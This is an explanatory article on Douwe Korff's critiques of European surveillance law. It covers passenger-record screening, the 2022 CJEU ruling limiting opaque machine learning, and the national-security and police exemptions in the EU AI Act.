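# Douwe Korff's human-rights critiques of the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe AI Convention

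## Douwe Korff's career and his work on state surveillance

Douwe Korff is a Dutch human rights and data protection lawyer and an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University. Since 2022 he has criticised Europe's two binding instruments on artificial intelligence, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI Convention. The Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets conditions on others according to risk. The Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024. Korff objects that both leave out the uses of AI that most threaten people's rights, namely those in national security, defence and cross-border policing. He had developed much of that argument before either text existed, in studies of phone records, airline bookings and the tapping of internet cables.

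### Training, posts and clients

Korff studied at the Free University of Amsterdam and the European University Institute in Florence, according to the biography in Biometric Update's *Articles By Douwe Korff*. He then headed research on Europe at Amnesty International. In the 1980s he advised Amnesty on what the new data-protection laws would mean for it, according to London Metropolitan University's *State and corporate power, human rights and privacy in the emerging digital environment*, a 2013 account of his influence that the university submitted to a national assessment of research. In the 1990s the European direct-marketing association and several large companies paid him to advise on the drafts and final text of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive.

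After that, his main clients were public bodies, including the European Commission, the Council of Europe and the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner. From 2004 he usually worked with Ian Brown, a specialist in information security and internet policy then at Oxford. Their 2010 study for the Commission examined whether EU data-protection law could cope with new technology. It contributed to the reform that produced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the Commission cited it in its first outline of the plan. The university also credits a Korff and Brown opinion with helping to defeat ACTA, an international agreement against counterfeiting that the European Parliament rejected in 2012. However, a university has reason to overstate its researchers' influence in such a document, and ACTA had many other opponents.

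His ties to campaigners are just as long. He has sat on the advisory council of the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank, since 2004, and has worked with Privacy International, Liberty and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, another campaigning body, published his main opinion on the AI Act. about:intel, a site on surveillance policy, lists visiting posts at Zagreb, Rijeka, Yale and Oxford. Most of his output, though, is commissioned studies and legal opinions, which are best read as the work of a skilled advocate.

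Korff has also worked with the biometrics industry. He was the leading European lawyer in setting up EuroPriSe, an EU-backed scheme that certifies products for privacy, and as one of its accredited experts he helped ValidSoft, a voice-biometrics firm, win four of its seals. In 2018 he became ValidSoft's data protection officer, overseeing its compliance with data-protection law. His undated biography on Biometric Update gives no end date for the appointment, so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

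### Two European systems

Readers need to distinguish the European Union from the Council of Europe to follow Korff's argument. The two share a flag, and newspapers regularly confuse them.

The EU has 27 Member States and its own legal order. Its regulations apply directly inside those states, and national judges must refuse to apply national laws that conflict with them. Its highest court, the EU Court of Justice, sits in Luxembourg and interprets both EU legislation and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter always binds EU bodies, but it binds Member States only when they apply EU law, so it does not cover what they do in areas outside EU law.

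The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and larger, with 46 member states, including all 27 EU members, the United Kingdom and Turkey. It works through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which all 46 states have ratified. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the Convention, which covers everything those states do, including spying.

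An *exemption* takes an area outside a law altogether, leaving no conditions under that law for a court to check. The AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them. An *exception* keeps the area inside the law but allows departures from a rule on stated conditions. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, a state may intrude on someone's privacy for the sake of national security, but only if a law permits the intrusion and it is necessary in a democratic society, and the Strasbourg court checks both conditions.

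### After Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began to reveal that American and British agencies were collecting internet traffic on a massive scale, partly by tapping the fibre-optic cables that carry it between continents. Korff gave evidence to the European Parliament's inquiry into this surveillance in October 2013 and to a House of Lords committee in January 2014. London Metropolitan University's *London Met expert helps shape UK security policy* (2014) reports that he told the Lords he was particularly concerned about "the blurring of the lines between national security and law enforcement". The concern is partly about jurisdiction, because the EU legislates on police co-operation but leaves intelligence to its member states. When the two kinds of work merge, it becomes hard to tell which rules apply, or whether any do.

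He set out the full position that December, in a paper for Nils Muižnieks, then the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights. Korff (2014), in *The rule of law on the Internet and in the wider digital world*, wrote that in human-rights law national security is "not a card that trumps all other considerations", and that courts should decide what the term covers. He took his threshold from the Johannesburg Principles, drafted by the free-speech organisation Article 19, under which a state may invoke national security only against threats to "the very fabric and basic institutions of the nation". He thought terrorism sometimes reaches that level but is mostly a matter for the police. The Commissioner's recommendations added that a state restricting rights in the name of national security must show that ordinary criminal law could not meet the threat. Korff stressed this requirement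 in his own summary, EDRi's *Ground-breaking paper on internet rule of law launched by Council of Europe* (2014).

Korff next criticised the secrecy of the rules governing intelligence agencies. Many countries had few published laws on these agencies, and some had none. He argued that no one can call the agencies' work lawful until people can know the rules, because European human-rights law requires any restriction of a right to rest on clear, accessible and foreseeable rules. He also held that a state owes these rights to anyone its agencies' actions affect, at home or abroad. The United States formally rejects that reading of human-rights treaties. The disagreement mattered in practice because most of Europe's internet traffic passed through American companies or cables.

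One passage of the paper anticipates his later work on AI. Agencies were already mining large sets of data, such as airlines' passenger records, for profiles of terrorists. Korff objected that such profiles are unreliable when the target is very rare, that they can unintentionally discriminate by race or religion, and that nobody can effectively challenge decisions based on them, because even the officials who carry them out do not fully understand the reasoning. He developed all these points in a later opinion on passenger data.

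In the paper, Korff argued that the Council of Europe must take the lead in regulating intelligence agencies because EU law expressly excludes national security from the Union's powers, while the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. That conclusion now looks dated, because six years later the EU Court of Justice interpreted the exclusion more narrowly than he had.

### "Sole responsibility" and its limits

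The exclusion rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the EU to respect its members' essential state functions and ends with the words "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments have tended to read this as putting whatever a state does for national security beyond EU law. It can also be read more narrowly, as making each state responsible for its own national security while leaving open whether other EU rules, such as those on privacy, still apply to the means it chooses.

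The Court took the narrower reading in *La Quadrature du Net*, an October 2020 judgment named after the French digital-rights association that brought one of the challenges. French and Belgian laws required telecom companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Several governments argued that such laws served national security and so fell outside EU law. The Court answered, at paragraph 99, that a national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

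The Court distinguished between an exemption and an exception in the EU's e-Privacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. One article exempts state activities in the field of security from the directive. Another, Article 15(1), lets states pass necessary and proportionate laws that depart from confidentiality for security purposes. The Court placed data-retention laws under Article 15(1) because they regulate how companies handle data, which the directive governs, and because the article would be pointless if every law made under it escaped the directive. Data-retention laws therefore had to satisfy the Charter. The directive does not cover an agency that intercepts communications itself without placing any duty on a telecom company, but the Court noted that national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to that agency.

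Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, trace the Court's reasoning through a decade of cases and call part of it "rather circular". In *Tele2*, in 2016, the Court conceded that retention laws concern activities characteristic of states, but two years later, in *Ministerio Fiscal*, it held that they could not be regarded as such. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou's larger complaint is that protection now depends on who handles the data. If a ministry orders a phone company to store everyone's call records, the Charter applies. If an intelligence service breaks into a journalist's phone with Pegasus, spyware that gives access to everything on the device, the Charter probably does not apply, although the intrusion is far deeper.

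At paragraph 135 of the judgment, the Court also defined the responsibility in Article 4(2) as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. That includes preventing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social order. The threshold is close to the one Korff had proposed in 2014, but the Court's standard example was terrorism, which he had wanted to leave mostly to the police. The definition matters in practice because only a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present, or foreseeable, can justify making companies keep everybody's data, and then only for a limited time. Fighting ordinary crime, even serious crime, is not enough to justify it.

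Paragraph 135 is good authority for holding governments to a narrow meaning of national security, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Court wrote it while explaining what can justify data retention, and had settled the reach of EU law earlier in the judgment on other grounds. Second, the line it draws between national and public security is unclear. As Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou point out, the Court has defined public security, which does fall under EU law, in terms of threats to public institutions, the survival of the population and even military interests. Terrorism appears under both national and public security.

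### Foreign agencies, and the "hole"

Three months earlier, in July 2020, the same court had annulled Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which companies sent personal data from the EU to the United States. It did so in *Schrems II* because US law did not limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and gave Europeans no effective remedy before an independent body. At paragraph 81, the Court held that Article 4(2) did not shield the NSA from this scrutiny, because the rule concerns only the EU's own Member States. Irion (2020), in *Schrems II and Surveillance*, therefore places the security powers of foreign states within the purview of EU law.

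EU law tests American intelligence agencies against the Charter before data may flow to the United States, but does not apply the same test to what French or German agencies do by themselves. Brookings' *The Court of Justice of the European Union in Schrems II* treats this "disconnect" as one of the two main problems with the ruling, and it is a fair point.

The European Parliament's civil liberties committee asked Korff and Brown what should replace Privacy Shield. In their July 2021 study, *Exchanges of personal data after the Schrems II judgment*, they found that US surveillance law "manifestly" fails European standards. Computer Weekly's *Privacy Shield* gives their reasons: some of the governing rules are secret, others are too vague to count as law in the European sense, and the statutes allow spying for political and economic ends. American officials also maintain that collecting data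 does not interfere with privacy until somebody looks at it, which Korff and Brown consider incompatible with European law.

Korff and Brown asked Washington to limit bulk collection, set stricter standards for choosing targets, cut the default retention period from five years to three and give Europeans access to an independent tribunal. They also proposed a stronger scheme under which US companies would certify their own compliance. Agence Europe's *MEPs doubt effectiveness of a self-certification system for transfer of personal data* reported that members of the committee doubted this idea when they discussed the study that November. The United States changed its rules mainly by executive order, in October 2022, and the Commission approved a successor to Privacy Shield the following July.

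The study also criticised Europe. Korff and Brown accepted that EU law does not cover Member States' agencies when they act alone, and they called this a "hole" in that law. They wanted European agencies to meet the standard that the Court had set for American ones. They proposed a treaty between the 30 states of the EU and the European Economic Area and the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. As a first step, all 35 states would promise not to spy on one another's citizens without the agreement of the citizen's own state. Brown told Computer Weekly that "it would not be easy", which seems to understate the difficulty, since the press had reported a month earlier that Denmark's secret service helped the NSA to spy on Angela Merkel.

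Korff has also called for national security agencies to come under EU law and the Charter. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou share this aim, but observe that scholars who argue for it usually rely on the data-retention judgments. Those judgments don't support the argument, because in them the Court left agencies that act alone outside EU law. The claim that EU law covers these agencies is therefore wrong as a description of current law, though it remains tenable as a proposal for reform. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou would instead make EU law apply wherever a measure affects a person's data, whoever carries it out.

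According to Korff and Brown, the European Convention on Human Rights partly "patched" the hole, since it binds every EU member and contains no exemption for spies. They added that the Strasbourg court has been somewhat less strict on surveillance than the Luxembourg one. The case law supports that comparison. In May 2021, in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, the Strasbourg judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if independent safeguards apply at every stage, though they found that the British system had fallen short. The previous October, the Luxembourg court had ruled in *Privacy International* that the United Kingdom could not make telecom companies hand over everyone's traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies. The Convention is also a slow remedy, because an applicant must normally try the national courts before going to Strasbourg, and a win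 there does not in itself strike down the offending law; the government has to change it.

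## Screening air passengers and the 2022 ruling on opaque AI

Korff's argument against unexplainable AI grew out of a dispute over airline bookings. Passenger name records, or PNR data, are the files that airlines and travel agents create when someone books a trip. *Passenger Name Records, data mining & data protection* (Korff, 2015), a report for the Council of Europe, lists names, flights, addresses, phone numbers, card details, hotel and car reservations, disabilities, and requests for kosher or halal meals among the details they can hold. For most of the twentieth century, the authorities rarely sought these records and typically needed a judge's warrant to get them. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States began to demand them in bulk. The EU followed in April 2016 with the PNR Directive, which requires Member States to screen air passengers for terrorists and other serious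 criminals.

### From booking to confirmed hit

Every Member State has a Passenger Information Unit, which receives up to 19 categories of data on each passenger from airlines and uses them to assess people before they land or leave. Airlines must send the data for flights between the EU and the rest of the world. States may add flights within the EU, and all of them did, as the legal scholar Christian Thönnes wrote in Verfassungsblog's *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022). Belgium also included trains, buses and ferries.

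The unit's computers compare each record with databases of people and objects that the authorities are already looking for, and with "pre-determined criteria", patterns meant to pick out offenders whom nobody has yet identified. In Finland, the databases include police, customs and border-guard files and the Schengen Information System, a shared European database of alerts (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025, *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*). The Commission, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023), describes the criteria as search criteria drawn from criminal investigations and intelligence. One of the earliest American rules picked out people who had bought a one-way ticket with cash. The units can also use the bookings they collect to revise the criteria or write new ones. Thönnes (2021) notes that researchers, including Korff, expect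 self-learning software to produce such patterns. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the law lets the authorities keep their methods secret.

A match of either kind is a "hit", which an official must review "by non-automated means". The unit may pass the passenger's data to the police, customs or border guards only if the official confirms the hit, and only case by case. Those authorities then decide whether to question or search the traveller or do nothing, so a confirmed hit means only that an official thought the traveller worth a closer look.

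### What Korff objected to

Korff had attacked the scheme while it was still a proposal. In his 2015 report, which he prepared with advice from Marie Georges, a Council of Europe expert, he argued that passport data and basic flight details are enough to find a person already on a wanted list. He concluded that the only reason to demand the rest of every passenger's booking record is to build profiles. In his view, officials obscured this by using "identify" both for recognising a known suspect and for rating a stranger as a probable terrorist.

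The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights association, later challenged Belgium's PNR law, and the country's Constitutional Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the Directive complied with the Charter. In November 2021 Korff wrote the nearly 150-page *Opinion on the Passenger Name Record CJEU case* for the FREE Group, a network of experts on fundamental rights (Korff, 2021). He wanted the Court to apply two tests. Governments should have to prove, with data that others can check, that the screening had contributed significantly to fighting terrorism and serious crime. They should also have to prove that it had not seriously harmed the people screened.

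Korff found no such proof. The Commission had judged the Directive effective because Member States said it was, and the Dutch justice minister had relied on the authorities' word and on how widely they used the data. This is probably Korff's strongest point, since it doesn't depend on one's view of algorithms. He also argued that matching against unspecified national databases lacked a foreseeable basis in law, that single warning signs such as a "suspicious" travel agent were "highly questionable", and that the complex profiles were "inherently and irredeemably flawed". He based the last judgment on three objections to profiling he raised briefly in 2014 and developed in the 2015 report.

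### Looking for something very rare

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy alone and ignoring how rare its target is. Wernick and colleagues, citing Korff and EDRi, calculate that a screening system with 99.9% accuracy would still produce 500,000 false positives a year in the EU, meaning people wrongly flagged as belonging to the group sought.

To see how such a figure arises, suppose that 500 million people travel and 5,000 of them are real targets. The software flags 99% of the targets and 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 4,950 targets, but also about 500,000 of the other 499,995,000 travellers. Only about 1% of the roughly 505,000 people flagged are real targets.

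Korff calls this mathematically inevitable and says no improvement to the data or the algorithm can avoid it. That slightly overstates the arithmetic. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent traveller in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, about half of the people it flagged would be real targets. But a profile built from seat bookings and payment methods is unlikely to be nearly that accurate.

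A 1% success rate does not necessarily make screening useless. In the illustration, the software narrows a crowd with one target in 100,000 to a group with one in 100 and misses hardly any targets, which an investigator might welcome. Korff compares this with breast cancer screening, which works for women over 50 because the disease is common enough among them, but would swamp hospitals if extended to every woman over 15. Yet even among older women, most of those called back after a mammogram turn out to be healthy, and the programme works because further tests can settle who has cancer. No comparable test exists for terrorist intent, and Wernick and colleagues point out that the EU Court of Justice never defined a true positive. The base-rate argument is therefore strongest when combined with doubts about what happens after a passenger is flagged.

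In practice, most alerts have been false, though the reported shares vary widely. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) cites the judgment's figure that five out of six people flagged were false positives. Agence Europe relayed German press reports that nearly 99.7% of alerts in Germany were false. As reported, neither figure separates profile matches from mistaken name matches, so neither directly tests Korff's claim about profiles. Both also depend on officials' judgment of which hits were genuine.

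The public may mind false alarms less than Korff does, though majority tolerance does not settle a question of individual rights. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that respondents would accept a false-positive rate of 14.7% on flights and 9.7% on ships. Applied to 500 million air travellers, the first rate would mean more than 70 million false alarms. The researchers suggest that Finns' unusual trust in their authorities may explain the result, and wonder whether people can properly weigh harm that falls on others.

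### Bias, and the missing remedy

Korff's second objection is that profiles can discriminate without anyone intending it. The Directive bans the use of sensitive data, such as religion or ethnic origin, but he thinks this misses the problem, because a profile can penalise a minority through a postcode or length of residence even if no programmer has thought of race. In the full 2015 report, published by the Council of Europe, he drew on the work of Oscar Gandy, an American scholar of surveillance, who found that statistically rational sorting tends to reinforce existing inequality. The risk grows in self-learning systems, because earlier results feed into later ones. Korff proposed constantly checking the outcomes for each group. In *Did the PNR judgment address the core issues raised by mass surveillance?*, Korff (2024) found that neither the Commission nor the Member States had even tried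 this for the PNR system, so the risk of discrimination remains unmeasured.

His third objection is that flags are hard to contest, as they were in the American system he described in 2015. Between 2007 and 2014, a US complaints office handled more than 185,000 requests from travellers, and about 98% of the applicants proved to be false positives. The office could help people whom the system had confused with someone on a watchlist, but it could not offer redress to those whom the rules themselves had wrongly rated high-risk. Officials said other procedures would protect these people, but the details were secret.

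In January 2005, officers in San Francisco handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford doctoral student who was using a wheelchair, because an FBI mistake had put her on the no-fly list. The government resisted correcting the mistake for years, but a court was eventually able to find it. Korff argued that when software has adjusted its own weights many times, almost nobody can explain the result, so the traveller cannot rebut it and the official reviewing the hit has little information to assess.

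### The judgment of June 2022

Korff had hoped the Court would strike down the Directive. On 21 June 2022, in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court upheld it but sharply limited what it allows. States may screen all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, a test the Court took from *La Quadrature du Net*. Otherwise they must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports. The Court also reduced the normal period for keeping the data from five years to six months. Thönnes, who had worked for a German organisation litigating against the Directive, complained in Verfassungsblog that several of these limits have no basis in its text and that the Court should have annulled the Directive.

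The Court acknowledged a "fairly substantial" number of false positives. It thought they made the system less useful but not unsuitable, provided that officials checked each match properly. Korff called the Court's failure to confront the base-rate fallacy and demand evidence "a lethal defect" in the ruling. Wernick and colleagues agree that human review is a poor answer to false positives, because an official may catch a discriminatory match but most false positives need not have a discriminatory cause.

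Korff got much of what he wanted on opacity in paragraphs 193 to 195 of the ruling. The Court held that the units may not use machine learning that can alter the assessment process, its criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review", and it gave two grounds. First, the Directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined", so they cannot change by themselves. Second, AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Such technology could leave the human reviewer with no real task, and it may deprive the passenger of the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, in particular the chance to show that a result was discriminatory.

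Under paragraphs 205 and 206, states must give reviewers objective criteria for verifying a match and clear rules to ensure respect for privacy, data protection and non-discrimination (Articles 7, 8 and 21 of the Charter). Thönnes could not find the objective criteria in the judgment.

### How far the ruling reaches

In his October 2022 opinion for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Korff drew a general rule from these paragraphs. He calls an AI system unexplainable if nobody can establish why it produced a result, so that the person affected cannot challenge it. He argues that EU law now bars such systems from any decision that significantly affects a person's rights, in every field EU law covers. Extending the rule beyond airports is plausible, because Article 47 applies wherever EU law does, and an asylum seeker who cannot learn why software marked her as a risk is as badly placed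 as an air passenger. Two 2023 articles in Verfassungsblog also discussed the judgment. One, published in May, argued that it contains "a plethora of relevant standards for future security instruments", and the other applied paragraph 195 to self-learning risk models at borders.

But the Court was interpreting one directive, and its first ground depends on that directive's term "pre-determined" criteria, so it does not carry over to laws without that term. Only the second ground could apply more widely, and the Court worded it cautiously, saying that it "might" be impossible to understand a match and that the technology "may" deprive people of a remedy. Korff reads this as a finding that opaque systems violate "the very essence" of the right to a remedy. Under the Charter, a state can justify a proportionate limit on a right but never one that destroys its essence, so if Korff is right, no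 threat could be grave enough to excuse an unexplainable system. Paragraph 195 does not mention essence, though it is hard to see what remains of a remedy when the reasons for a decision are unknowable.

Korff concedes that the ban is also not permanent, because it no longer applies once a system's results can be explained. Thönnes expected security agencies to exploit this, writing in Verfassungsblog that they could circumvent the ban "if they just use the right AI systems". Some future software may produce satisfactory explanations, and some existing methods already combine machine learning with human intervention. An agency could, for example, train a model on old bookings, have an official approve the resulting criteria and then freeze them. That would arguably meet the first ground, and the case would depend on whether anyone could explain a particular match. Wernick and colleagues likewise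 think that an explainable self-learning system open to human intervention could comply. They add that the AI Act conditionally permits self-learning systems in law enforcement, but that the Court's limits may still prevail because the Act leaves data-protection law and fundamental rights intact.

The best reading of the ruling is narrower than Korff's but still supports his case. An authority that uses AI under EU law to make a decision against someone must be able to give reasons that a court can examine. If it cannot, the person has a strong ground of challenge under Article 47. The ruling does not settle that opaque AI is prohibited across all EU law.

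### Later rulings on explanation

The Court returned to automated decisions in two cases about credit, both under the GDPR. In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency scored her, and the agency would not fully disclose how it calculated the score. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR generally forbids such decisions when they significantly affect someone, with exceptions for contracts, consent and authorising laws. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries lawyers' articles, human intervention takes a decision outside this rule only if it involves real deliberation. The reasoning supports Korff's distrust of officials who merely approve what the computer proposes, but the Court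 did not ban opaque scoring.

The Court's February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* came closer to Korff's position. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court tied the right to an explanation to the customer's ability to contest the decision. A company would struggle to comply if nobody could explain its system, so Korff's conclusion nearly follows for decisions covered by these GDPR rules.

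The customer's right does not extend so easily to policing, the field Korff cares about most. The Court based that right on the GDPR's access rules, but a separate directive governs data that the police hold. The directive's right of access does not expressly include the logic behind an automated decision, and states may restrict access to protect public or national security. A traveller flagged by a Passenger Information Unit would have to rely on the 2022 judgment and the Charter.

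Korff also expected the European Court of Human Rights to follow the EU's Court of Justice, but there is little evidence for this. The Strasbourg court's *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2025), which its Registry prepared and which does not bind the judges, cites a 2008 ruling that a state pioneering new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the court condemned Russia's use of facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester. It objected to the use of such an intrusive technology against a harmless demonstration under very loose rules, and did not have to decide whether anyone could explain how the software had matched his face.

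## Korff's objections to the EU AI Act

In an October 2022 opinion for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), Korff applied his rule against unexplainable systems to the AI Act, calling on legislators to prohibit them. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on legislation, were still negotiating the text. Korff also attacked the clauses that would exempt intelligence services, armies and cross-border policing from the Act. In its summary, ECNL warned that these clauses would create "a largely digital rights-free zone".

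The adopted Act does not prohibit unexplainable systems, but it does regulate "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, migration, welfare and hiring. Makers must design these systems so that operators can interpret the results, and Article 86 entitles someone seriously affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system". This is less than Korff wanted, since an asylum officer could truthfully explain that a risk score had counted heavily against an applicant even if nobody knew why the score was high. The applicant would then have to rely on the right to a remedy under the Charter.

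### National security

The Commission's draft of April 2021 exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. Governments then added an exemption for national security, citing the "sole responsibility" clause in Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty. Korff replied that intelligence agencies exchange results with bodies bound by EU law. For example, a security service's software might rate a man as a likely extremist, and the service might pass the rating to border guards. The guards could then act on a result that EU law would have stopped them from producing themselves. Korff wanted rules against such circumvention rather than a blanket exemption. According to ECNL, he would have accepted only exemptions that were proportionate and did not undermine EU law on data protection or the single market.

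Legislators partly addressed Korff's objection. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. Under recital 24, in the Act's preamble, an exempt system falls under the Act if someone uses it for policing, even temporarily, and a system sold for both purposes must comply from the start. But the recital does not expressly cover passing a system's results to another body, which was Korff's concern. If the service keeps the software and sends the guards only a name, it is unclear whether anyone has used the system for law enforcement.

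Campaigners fear that governments could get round the Act more simply by citing national security. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* points out that a government could use this exemption to put a protest under AI surveillance and avoid the stricter rules for the police. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi told Computer Weekly that the exemption was a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

The governments' argument about competence is stronger than those complaints suggest. The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, and these do not include power over espionage. *La Quadrature du Net* does not supply that power, because it left agencies that act alone outside EU law. The AI Act regulates how people use a tool as well as how companies sell it. Without an exemption, an intelligence service that wrote its own software to sift intercepted messages might have to document it, assess its risks and answer to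 a civilian regulator, which is hard to reconcile with "sole responsibility". Even with the exemption, the service must still comply with constitutional and human-rights law.

This argument works for the state's own activities, but Article 2(3) also covers private companies. Governments had tried almost the same wording in 2021, in a bill on electronic privacy that never became law. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, considers the inclusion of private companies a breach of the Court's case law, which leaves only purely governmental action outside EU law. Vogiatzoglou notes that this case law has the rank of primary EU law and so overrides the Act. The breach is only arguable, though, because *La Quadrature du Net* concerned the scope of an existing directive and did not oblige legislators to give every new law the same scope. No court has yet ruled on Article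 2(3).

Vogiatzoglou nonetheless doubts that the exemption will matter much in practice. Data-protection law still applies where an agency's data came from an internet company or the police, and so does the Charter. Agencies also depend on commercial developers, who would need to make one version of a product that complied with the Act for the police and another that did not for intelligence agencies. The second version might never be profitable. Research with EU security funding must also follow EU law. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the exemption may be more of a "power play" than a rule that anyone uses.

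The commercial part of that prediction looks too hopeful. Recital 24 lets an agency use a product made for the police, modified or not, for national security purposes outside the Act, so the agency does not need a second version. The supplier will have met the Act's design standards, which gives some protection, but other rules, such as the limits on live facial recognition, apply only to use and so would not bind the agency. Data-protection law is the better safeguard, except against an agency that gathers all its data itself.

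### Military AI

Military AI was exempted officially because it falls under defence policy, which governments control, and the international law of armed conflict. Korff argued that because the EU already regulates the defence market, it could control which AI systems companies sell to armies even if it could not tell armies how to use them. He asked the EU to extend the Act to systems developed for military or dual use and to align its foreign and defence policies with a ban on unexplainable AI.

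EU practice gives Korff some support. Directives from 2009 govern how armed forces buy equipment and how companies move it between Member States. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, does not finance lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control. But Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets a Member State take measures in the arms trade that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The EU could probably have set some conditions on military AI, but the treaties did not require it to.

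The adopted Act covers dual-use products but excludes purely military ones, so it meets only the first half of Korff's demand. *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes the military exemption as "a design choice".

### Police forces, EU agencies and foreign partners

Europol, which supports national police forces, and Frontex, the EU's border agency, each have their own founding regulation. Korff assumed that such separate rules would place them and other police bodies outside the Act. He argued that separate rules did not justify exempting them, since the Charter always binds EU agencies.

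Korff worried more than he needed to on this point, because both the Commission's draft and the final Act cover EU agencies. Europol and Frontex have duties under the Act whenever they develop or use AI, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, can fine them up to €1.5 million for a forbidden practice. The Act also covers national police forces.

The Act makes exceptions for police and migration authorities. They register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. In an emergency, the police may start using a system before a regulator has approved it, as long as they apply for approval without delay. The longest delay in compliance is for the EU's large databases on migrants, visas and wanted persons. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI components that enter service in these databases before August 2027 need not comply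 until the end of 2030. Korff still objects to what he calls exemptions for justice and home affairs. Most of these are exceptions that leave the police subject to the Act, though secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether they comply.

Korff objected more sharply to the exemption for foreign authorities. Recital 11 of the draft extended the Act to systems outside the EU whose results were used inside it, so that nobody could avoid the rules by running a system abroad. But it exempted foreign authorities working under agreements on police and judicial co-operation, to take account of existing arrangements with those partners. Korff thought this exemption permitted the circumvention that the recital was meant to prevent. An American agency could run a system that the Act would not allow in Europe and send the results to a European police force.

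Article 2(4) of the final Act keeps the exemption, but only if the foreign country provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The supervisors of police and judicial authorities are supposed to assess those safeguards, and the preamble makes the European force that receives the results responsible for using them lawfully. This answers much of the objection on paper, but the supervisors would have to judge foreign systems whose workings they may never see. The preamble also only calls for governments to make their "utmost efforts" to align future agreements with the Act.

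### Facial recognition in public places

Korff also wanted to ban all remote biometric identification in public places, meaning the identification of people at a distance by matching their faces or other bodily features against a database. The ban in Article 5 of the Act is narrower. It covers only real-time use by the police and has three exceptions. The police may use these systems to search for missing people and particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use must be permitted by national law and approved by a court or independent authority. In urgent cases, the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

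Using the same software on recorded footage is high-risk but lawful, and needs approval within 48 hours. The Article 5 ban does not cover shops or stadiums, which fall under the GDPR, and border-control areas don't count as public places. Korff's demand therefore largely failed, although the list of crimes for which courts could authorise live searches for suspects is shorter than in the Commission's 2021 draft.

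In 2025 Hungary outlawed participation in Pride events and authorised facial recognition against those who attended. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* describes this as a possible direct breach of Article 5. Attending a march falls far short of the seriousness that Article 5 requires. Hungary had not claimed the national-security exemption. If it had, the question would have been whether a parade could threaten the state, and the narrow definition of national security in *La Quadrature du Net* would have been the obvious argument that it could not.

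### Sensitive data in AI training

Korff's more recent work concerns an earlier stage, when developers gather the data from which AI models learn. Much of it comes from scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, which collects personal data about people who have never heard of the developer. Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis to use these data. Developers usually cite "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without consent if it needs them for a lawful aim and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. Article 9 forbids the use of sensitive data, such as those revealing someone's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, except in ten listed situations.

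On 8 October 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on legitimate interest. They implied that a company could rely on legitimate interest to process sensitive data if it also met one of the conditions in Article 9 of the GDPR. Eight days later, Korff (2024) objected in *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data* that this was too loose. He found only three situations in Article 9 where legitimate interest could apply: a political party, church or union using its members' data, data people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, and legal claims.

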